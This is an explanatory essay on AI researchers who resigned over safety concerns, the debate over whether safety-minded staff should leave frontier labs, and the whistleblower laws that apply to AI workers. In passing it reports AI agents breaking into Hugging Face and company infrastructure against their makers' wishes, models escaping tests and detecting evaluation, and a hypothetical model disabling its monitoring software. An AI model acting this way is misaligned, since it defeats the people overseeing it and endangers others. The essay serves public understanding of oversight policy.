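A group that leaves together harms the company far more than one person leaving, but to change a decision it has to make a demand that managers hear while they still have time to agree. OpenAI's staff made such a demand in November 2023 and got their chief executive back without leaving. Several people quitting in the same week may have no such effect. CNN (2026) described the number of departures from xAI that February as unusual even for an industry where people often change jobs. But those leaving made no common demand in public, and Elon Musk attributed the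 exits to a reorganisation meant to speed up growth.

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded a rival, Anthropic, with former colleagues in 2021. OpenAI said when he left that their project would probably focus less on products and more on research. The founders lost their say over OpenAI's models but gained control of a company where they could write the safety policy and, five years later, refuse the Pentagon. This is far more power than anyone else who resigned has obtained. They also created OpenAI's strongest competitor, and people at each company now cite the other as a reason not to slow down.

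### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's efforts sincere. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

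On 8 September he announced his resignation on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him making different charges against his two employers. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no competitor would be as careful.

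Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and in November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule, and in the Axios interview he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But he expected that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race will cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He said models were also becoming harder to monitor, since they could detect when researchers were testing them and would reason about it. He also felt that his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pushing ahead.

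Huamani's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the post reached more than 100 million people overnight. A week later it had over 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. By then CNN, CBS and Fox News had interviewed Coxon, the singer Sheryl Crow had mentioned him on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ had asked Matt Damon about human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

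Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads its work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was right, that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". An employer can more easily dismiss a recruit of four months as unrepresentative than the heads of two of its own teams.

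Nolan points to a precedent for Hubinger's number, a 2022 survey that most of the public had never heard of. The typical machine-learning researcher surveyed put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that within a week chief executives of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and thought these calls had added to the attention Coxon's post was already getting.

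### What Coxon caused, and what came after him anyway

Some effects of Coxon's resignation are easy to trace. Hubinger and Marks were answering him, and the television interviews were about him. Mowshowitz, in a later post on OpenAI's safety culture, calls the resignation the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people start to voice an opinion they already held because they see others doing so. That seems a fair description of September, when many AI researchers said in public what they had been saying in private.

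It is much harder to credit Coxon with the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, because leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had backed similar ideas before he resigned. In January, Dario Amodei told an audience at Davos that AI was progressing too fast and that regulation should force the industry's leaders to slow down, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Both companies endorsed the staff letter of July, which asked for tools to pace AI development. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post supporting voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

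The public had other reasons to worry. *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Jingnan, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had gone out of control over several months. One cluster broke into Hugging Face and another compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in showed that the agents understood people did not want them to do this. Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests, and people had protested in July against data centres across the United States (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*).

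People who left earlier had said much the same as Coxon, with far less effect. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that it would make responsible decisions about very advanced AI. Understanding AI doesn't claim to know why Coxon's message had more effect. The most likely reason is that by September people had read about AI agents breaking into a real company and no longer had to imagine such incidents.

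An internal record of managers changing a plan because of Coxon would be good evidence that he changed a company's conduct, but no such record is public. A step that a company had refused before 8 September and took soon after would also be good evidence. The best candidate is Sam Altman's promise, four days after Coxon's post, to give outside evaluators better access. The promise fits Coxon's worry about oversight, and its timing suggests that his post may have contributed. But OpenAI's staff had already argued over such access during METR's investigation that summer.

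Other events that followed are less closely connected. AI companies were discussing whether to audit one another by the end of September, and six of them had signed an accord with the White House by 13 October, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026). The United States and China also began a dialogue on AI, but that meeting was already scheduled, with AI safety on its agenda. Congress has passed no law to pause AI.

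The companies did not visibly slow down, either. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its best public model. Both companies had paused some training and testing over the summer, but this was to investigate the break-ins. By 19 November, Mowshowitz was listing new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These might have come out even sooner without Coxon, but there is no sign that he delayed any model. On the public evidence, he did a great deal to make AI risk a mainstream subject, and perhaps made it easier for executives to repeat in September what they had said before.

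### Leike, Sharma, Hitzig and Robinson

Four other public resignations give some idea of how companies usually respond.

| Who left | Stated reason | Company's reply | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do | OpenAI dissolved Leike's team and created a safety committee |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Constant pressure to set aside what mattered most | It thanked him and said he had not been in charge of its wider safeguards | Anthropic dropped a core safety commitment |
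| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising would tempt the company to manipulate users | It had already promised that adverts would not affect ChatGPT's answers | OpenAI kept testing adverts |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | A careless safety culture | It was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary | No public commitment to the changes he asked for |

Leike had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever, who resigned the same week. The team was meant to find ways to control AI far more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough of it, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman. It is now a committee of the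 OpenAI Foundation and can halt a release.

This may be the most lasting result of any resignation at a frontier AI company, but Leike's departure was not the only cause. The scandal over OpenAI's exit paperwork broke in the same fortnight, and the company had recently begun training its next flagship model, an obvious time to announce a safety committee. OpenAI also disbanded the team whose work he had wanted it to support.

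Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other crises. He felt he could not act with enough integrity at the company, and he left to study poetry. The letter named no decision he wanted Anthropic to reverse, so the company had little to answer. Tech Brew (2026) doubted that week that employees who "gesture vaguely" at such dangers would be the ones to stop anything. Within weeks, Anthropic removed a central promise from its safety policy, which was to hold back training if its safeguards weren't ready (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #69*).

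Hitzig gave specific reasons for resigning, whereas Sharma had been vague, but this didn't help her. She was an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, and she resigned as the company began testing adverts in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that she feared advertising would give the company one. She suggested alternatives, including independent oversight of how OpenAI uses people's data. But adverts were a new source of income for a company with enormous bills, and losing one researcher did it little harm by comparison. CNN saw that month's exits as a sign of tension between researchers worried about safety and executives eager for revenue.

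Of the four, Robinson is the hardest to dismiss as an outsider or an alarmist. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, longer than most of its staff. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aeroplanes safe or run a nuclear reactor. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and to plan with layers of redundancy, so that one human error could not cause a disaster. He also wanted new science, before anyone builds much more capable models, to make sure they behave safely when nobody is watching.

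Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called this criticism substantial and correct, and noted that Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about human extinction. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls, according to Digital Market Reports. It brought in outside evaluators in November, but that isn't the same as hiring safety engineers, and Altman had already promised it before Robinson left.

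The chief executive agreed with Leike when he left, and a prominent colleague agreed with Robinson. Agreeing is easy, because it makes the company look open to criticism without committing it to anything.

### What leaving costs the person and the company

How much money people lose by resigning depends on when they leave and what job they take next. Coxon forfeited all his Anthropic shares by leaving when he did. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after resigning, so he can't have gone long without a salary. Someone who leaves the industry, as Sharma did, gives up much more.

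Anyone who leaves can no longer see unreleased models, read internal test results or ask colleagues about recent failures. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Robinson wrote that today's systems were far more capable and dangerous than those of six months earlier. By the same reasoning, much of what he knows will be outdated by next spring.

The effect on reputation is mixed. Coxon felt he had to say his warning was "not a marketing stunt", because sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Robinson opened his essay by admitting that resignations like his had become "something of a cliché". But Coxon became famous, and Robinson soon explained his views at length on Ezra Klein's podcast. Nobody has followed enough of these people for long enough to say whether other employers avoid them.

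The most serious danger for the company is the one Wiblin describes, that others will follow or refuse to join. Researchers seem to move to the company they consider safer, as Leike, Schulman and Coxon did when they left OpenAI for Anthropic. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may therefore trouble the company more than Leike's troubled OpenAI, because Coxon told researchers that moving to the most careful company was not enough. Investors seem to have been less concerned, since they bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares ten weeks later.

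A departure can also leave fewer people to do the safety work. After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI moved the rest of their team into other groups. Robinson's exit does more harm to trust in the company than to its capacity for safety work. Readers of OpenAI's next safety report will know that the man who oversaw 12 of the earlier ones thinks the company is not nearly careful enough.

### Should people who care about safety leave?

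On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped to create modern AI, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. If they truly put safety first, he wrote, it was time to leave the frontier AI companies. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of releasing the next model.

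Bengio also rejects each company's argument that it must get there first because only it will use the technology well. He thinks no company or country is ready to build such AI safely, and that regulation won't come in time. He describes his own years of "motivated reasoning", when he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. As an alternative, he offers LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, so he was recruiting as well as advising. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

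Scott Alexander disagreed in a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for the view that careful companies, employees and countries should stop at once, whatever their competitors do. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. His fallback, Plan C, is for the companies that take alignment seriously to stay ahead of the rest, pause together near the most dangerous point, and use the time gained to make one system safe. If those companies' most safety-minded staff have already resigned, people less concerned about safety will be left to carry out Plan C.

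A July report in Fortune supports Alexander's point about what happens when only the careful stop. It said experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

Mowshowitz answered on 2 November. He accepts that Plan A may fail and that the world needs a fallback, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he argues that this doesn't oblige any given employee to work on the fallback, since some can prepare for Plan C while others campaign for Plan A. He also thinks that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. In his view, anyone building something that might kill everyone must justify staying, and he rejects outright the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway.

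The three positions depend on different beliefs about the same questions.

| | If I leave, who replaces me? | Does safety work inside the company help? | Does a public exit move opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | The good I do elsewhere outweighs what my replacement does | Too little to slow the race | Useful, but he relies more on people moving to safer projects |
| Alexander | Someone who cares less about safety | It could decide whether Plan C succeeds | Not enough to make a worldwide pause likely |
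| Mowshowitz | Possibly someone worse, but that doesn't excuse doing harmful work | It might, though the companies look likely to bungle it | Yes, and this can help both plans |

The answer to the first question depends heavily on the job. Suppose a company can replace a departing researcher with someone 95% as productive. If she was making models more capable, that work loses only a twentieth of what she contributed. If she was on a safety team and kept telling managers that a test was inadequate, and her equally skilled replacement prefers not to argue, the company loses that criticism, which productivity doesn't measure. Alexander's case for staying is therefore much stronger for people like Leike and Robinson than for people like Coxon, who trained models. A pretraining researcher who stays for the sake of safety has to use their position to object or organise, because the job itself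 works against safety.

On the second question, staying has a mixed record. Tomek Korbak gave METR's investigators valuable help that only an insider could have given, and OpenAI dismissed him a few weeks later. Hubinger stayed and can still say publicly that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, but saying so hasn't produced a plan. On the third question, the one spectacular piece of evidence is Coxon, who drew 170 million views. The next person would be rash to expect as many, because Sharma and Hitzig got a far smaller response seven months earlier.

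Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely the careful companies are to succeed. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and said that a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Anyone who shares Alexander's estimates has good reason to want conscientious people at the leading company, but if Habryka's doubts are right, those people are mostly helping to build something that will fail.

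Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the plan even on its own terms in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks it amounts to claiming that its supporters are the good guys and so should accelerate. Every competitor can make that claim about itself, and if they all act on it, they will create the race that everyone says they fear. He prefers rules that would still work if one's opponents followed them too.

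Alexander replied with comparisons, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander wrote that war is evil, but that he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace instead described a company that switches from AI safety work to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competitor's. Alexander's comparison assumes that a victory for the better side would be good, while Pace's assumes that the device is deadly whoever builds it, so the analogies restate the disagreement about Plan C's chances without settling it.

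In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop training more capable models, move the researchers who train them to alignment and products, and resume if no competitor followed. Instead of resigning or carrying on as before, staff could stay and press for a pause that doesn't put them out of work or permanently give a rival the lead.

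Alexander is also less opposed to resignations than the title of his Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, suggests. He passes on advice for employees who decide to leave, which is to talk first to Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice, and to leave as visibly as Coxon did. He adds that some of them may not have to leave, because they could threaten to quit unless the company meets their demands. Hitzig's employer could have met her demand, but Coxon, by his own account, wanted the whole industry to slow down, which Anthropic could not have brought about alone.

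## Reporting to the authorities: what the law protects

An engineer who can't persuade her managers and doesn't want to resign may decide to tell a government what the company is doing. This is a form of whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. She risks retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for raising a concern.

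A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single whistleblower law. Whether an engineer's report is protected depends on where she works, whether her employer has sold shares to the public, and how she describes the problem.

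### What a whistleblower law has to settle

Every whistleblower law limits who can use it. Some protect only employees, which leaves out the contractors who do much of the safety testing at AI companies. Nearly all cover reports of legal violations, and a few also cover reports of serious danger to the public. Protection also depends on who receives the report, so a law may protect an engineer who sends a document to a prosecutor but not one who sends it to a friend at a research institute.

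Someone who reports to the authorities can be wrong and still be protected. Most laws require a reasonable belief, one that a sensible person with the same knowledge could hold. That is a higher bar than good faith, which requires only an honest belief.

An employee punished for reporting her company may get her job back, lost pay or damages, but she first has to show that the report was the reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch, Sayidali and colleagues write. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for complaining. A law therefore helps employees much more if it makes the company prove its reasons.

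### California's SB 53

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned from a group of academics, recommended whistleblower protections in June 2025 as a way to make AI companies more open. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of that work, is now a trustee of Anthropic's trust. The state's AI safety law followed in September and took effect in January 2026.

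California already protected any employee who reported a violation of law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also protects reports of danger, but only those made by a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe more likely.

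Nobody yet knows how many people this definition covers. The legal research group LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a court could include anyone who works on information security, since theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A stricter court might include only the few people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The definition leaves out contractors; an analysis for the California Assembly lists their removal among the amendments to the bill.

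The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53 this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
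- carrying out a cyberattack, or something like murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. This part of the law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so an employee who fears that a lawful military use of a model will cause mass deaths can't rely on it. LawAI points out that a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out is also excluded, however large.

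Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a "federal authority", her own managers, or another covered employee with power to investigate. LawAI warns that the law does not define "federal authority" and that the term may not include members of Congress. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would probably count as covered employees. If they reasonably saw a catastrophic risk in models that nobody can monitor, SB 53 could protect what they told OpenAI's managers, but not what Mikita Balesni shared with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked for neither OpenAI nor a government.

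Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update the person who reported every month. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A channel like this might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023.

An employee can use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that she could therefore use the channel as intended and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her. The company is also free to try to find out who she is.

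If she does qualify, she has strong remedies in court. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can quickly order the company to undo the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. For someone a month from a vesting date, this may be worth more than damages several years later. The state's penalty is weak by comparison. It can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliating, according to LawAI, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns that in a little over ten minutes.

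SB 53 also creates new violations that staff who aren't covered employees can report. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking these rules is illegal, so any employee can report it under California's older whistleblower statute. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Assembly analysis says this limit was once $10 million.

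In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the journalist Winshell (2025) emphasises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. That criticism is fair for reports of danger, but "illusion" goes too far for the law as a whole. Before SB 53, an engineer who knew that her company was ignoring its own safety policy had no obvious violation to report, but now she often does.

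### New York, Illinois and London

New York's general labour law is broader than SB 53. It protects employees, former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI says that significant harm to one person can be enough. Workers normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger. When the state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, staff will also be able to report AI companies that break its rules on safety frameworks and incidents.

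Illinois has had a similar rule in its general Whistleblower Act since January 2025. It protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's London staff, protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. That protection mostly applies when they tell their employer or a designated regulator.

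OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. A law written specifically for their staff there protects those who report danger, but more narrowly than the general laws in New York, Illinois and Britain do.

### The European Union

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and member states carry it out through their own laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, and also colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in their place. LawAI thinks SB 53 should have included family members, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

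To be protected, a report must concern a breach of EU law, or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. Danger alone isn't enough, but the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. If her employer treats her badly afterwards, it has to prove that it did so for a reason other than the report.

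The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can use it to report and exchange messages with the office anonymously, in any official EU language. For about the first eight months, people who reported only breaches of the AI Act could stay anonymous, but the directive did not yet protect them. It now does, and people who report to the AI Office get the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

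The AI Office can also do more with a report than most recipients can. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and since August the Commission has been able to fine the company. Its weakness is that legal protection for reporting to it depends on where the employee works. National law can help an engineer in Paris or Dublin if her employer retaliates, but an engineer in San Francisco who sends the same report may have no protection that a California court would enforce.

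### Federal securities law

The federal protections that apply most readily to AI companies today cover reports of financial misconduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds, or a violation of any rule of the SEC, the securities regulator. They can report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress or their own manager. Someone who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can seek reinstatement and lost pay.

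The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, adds double back pay for people punished after reporting to the SEC. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can also receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation doesn't cover people who complained only inside the company.

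A listing therefore makes the most difference to people who speak to their managers first, as most do. At a private company such as OpenAI, an employee who suspects that her bosses are deceiving investors should go to the SEC before they can dismiss her. At Anthropic, Sarbanes-Oxley has protected employees who raise such suspicions with their bosses since the company's listing in November 2026. Staff at Google and Meta have had this protection for years, and SpaceX's listing extended it to staff at xAI.

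An SEC rule also forbids anyone, at a private or listed company, to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break this rule even if the employee ignores the threat and the company never sues. The rule was central to the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements.

None of this protects a warning about safety unless the company has misled someone with a financial interest. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the example of "AI washing", or exaggerating a business's use of AI. The SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers for this. A company might face a similar case if it falsely told shareholders that every model passed certain tests before use, and the falsehood mattered to investors. The False Claims Act lets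 an employee sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. This could matter at companies that sell models to the Pentagon.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former AI employees and contractors nationwide who report violations of federal law connected with AI, security failures that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or failures "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The security provision would probably have covered a memo like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner says he sent to OpenAI's directors in 2023.

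Under the bill, an employee could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager, and would need only to reasonably believe what she reported. If her employer retaliated, she would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department made no final decision within 180 days. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs, but the bill offers no reward for reporting.

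Sayidali and colleagues call this bill the strongest proposal so far, mainly because it covers reports of dangers that aren't illegal. Its wording is slightly narrower than that suggests, because the report must be about the company's failure to respond properly to a danger. An employer could argue that it had responded well enough, and the dispute would then be about whether the employee had reasonable grounds to think otherwise. The bill would also do little to protect embedded evaluators such as METR's researchers. It restrains whoever pays the person making the report, and METR pays its researchers, so the bill wouldn't obviously stop an AI company from ending METR's access.

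Early on, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending in November, Legal 500 reports. The defence bill was also unfinished in mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

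A House draft called the Great American AI Act contained its own whistleblower protections. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### An engineer and a failed safety test

Suppose a large AI company in San Francisco tests whether a new model will switch off the software that monitors it. The model does so in 4 of 200 trials, and the company's own limit is 1. The head of research gives it to 600 employees anyway, to help them write code, and says that a person will check every change. No customer can use the model and nobody has been hurt. An engineer who maintains the company's training software sees the results and wants to tell the attorney general. (The company and the numbers are invented.)

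The failed test is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the definition excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The company also does not have to publish a report on the model, since SB 53 requires one only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. It must send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the engineer may never see them.

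If she reports a danger, she probably won't qualify for the law's protection, because maintaining training software isn't obviously a job that involves managing the risk of critical incidents. A colleague on the monitoring team would meet that requirement, but he would still need reasonable cause to connect four bad trials with a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. He might have it if the 600 employees work on systems that the model could use to escape, but a court might not agree.

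An employee who learns that her company is using a model that exceeds a safety limit should first read the company's safety framework. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. If the framework commits the company to holding back any model that exceeds the limit, she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, and California's general whistleblower statute protects her whatever her job is. If the framework lets leaders accept the remaining risk, as OpenAI's does, they may have complied with it. Staff therefore have more protection at companies that make firmer commitments, and a company can reduce that protection by writing a vaguer framework.

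| Where or how she reports | The law probably protects her if | It probably doesn't if |
|---|---|---|
| California, as a danger | She manages such risks and can reasonably foresee a catastrophe | She has another job, or expects less harm |
| California, as a violation | The framework ruled out using the model | The framework let leaders accept the risk |
| New York office, as a danger | She can point to a substantial and specific danger | She has only a general fear of AI |
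| Paris office, to the AI Office | She reasonably believes that the company broke the AI Act | She knows of no duty that it broke |
| SEC | The company misled investors about its tests | Investors heard nothing false |
| Grassley's bill, if it passes | She reasonably believes that the response to the danger was inadequate | She could see that the human checks were adequate |

The European case is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The company would say its internal use falls under that exemption. The engineer could reply that 600 people writing production code are doing ordinary business. If she reasonably believed the exemption didn't apply, the directive should protect her even if a court later agreed with the company.

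If she took the results to METR's researchers, none of these laws would clearly protect her. Anthropic permits its staff to talk to METR, but it can withdraw that permission.

### Dangers that break no law

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI shows how hard an employee may have to work to present a danger as a violation of the law. Kim, an early xAI engineer, says that co-founder Jimmy Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. SB 53 was not yet in force when he was dismissed, and he sued in June 2026 under older California law. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his claim that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.

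That wording makes sense for a lawyer whose client's case depends on an illegal act. Another of Kim's allegations fits the law much better. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that he accuses Ba of misrepresenting a model's metrics to avoid a safety audit required by the EU. False metrics are easier to call a violation than a chatbot that might help someone build a weapon, although the weapon is the greater danger. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when Kim sued, and no court has tested his account.

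Sayidali and colleagues give the Hugging Face break-in as another example. Suppose an employee had realised beforehand that OpenAI's test environment was too weak to contain its models, and had told a government agency. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that warning, because running a badly isolated test may not have been illegal. There was plenty to report once the agents had broken in, but a report could no longer have prevented it.

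The most common objection to protecting such warnings is that staff would raise false alarms. AI companies employ many people who think the whole industry is dangerous, and an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might file a report to protect herself. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence of the poor work, which is a real burden.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" limits which reports are protected. Federal employees have worked under that standard for decades. In Chambers v. Department of the Interior (2008), a federal appeals court told judges to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Jacob Coxon's warning that companies are gambling with people's lives would probably be too general, while the engineer's report of four failed trials might qualify. A mistaken report takes some of an official's time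 but doesn't force anyone to stop a project. SB 53's far higher threshold, by contrast, may keep an employee silent while she tries to work out whether 50 people could die.

Trade secrets are a better reason for caution. A useful report on a dangerous model may reveal how the company built it, and government offices leak and get hacked. SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets before sharing a report. Companies already trust governments with such secrets when they apply for patents or submit drugs for approval, so the risk doesn't seem large enough to justify keeping officials uninformed.

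But employees can also face liability for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law lets someone reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official without liability, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It gives no clear immunity to an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law. Grassley's bill would ban retaliation against her but doesn't extend this immunity to her. A sentence extending it would be an easy improvement.

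LawAI largely agrees with the remaining objection, that officials can't yet judge such reports. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to order a company to change course, and no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. LawAI wants the two state offices to get access to specialists. Officials' lack of expertise is a good reason to hire them, but employees still need protection in the meantime, because an official who knows little about AI has a greater need for someone who can explain a failed test. Analysts for the California Senate made a similar point when they cited the opacity of AI models as a reason to protect the experts who work on them.

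An employee with evidence that the company broke its framework gives the attorney general a case to take to court. A report about a danger that breaks no law can achieve less, because an official with no power to penalise the company can only ask questions.

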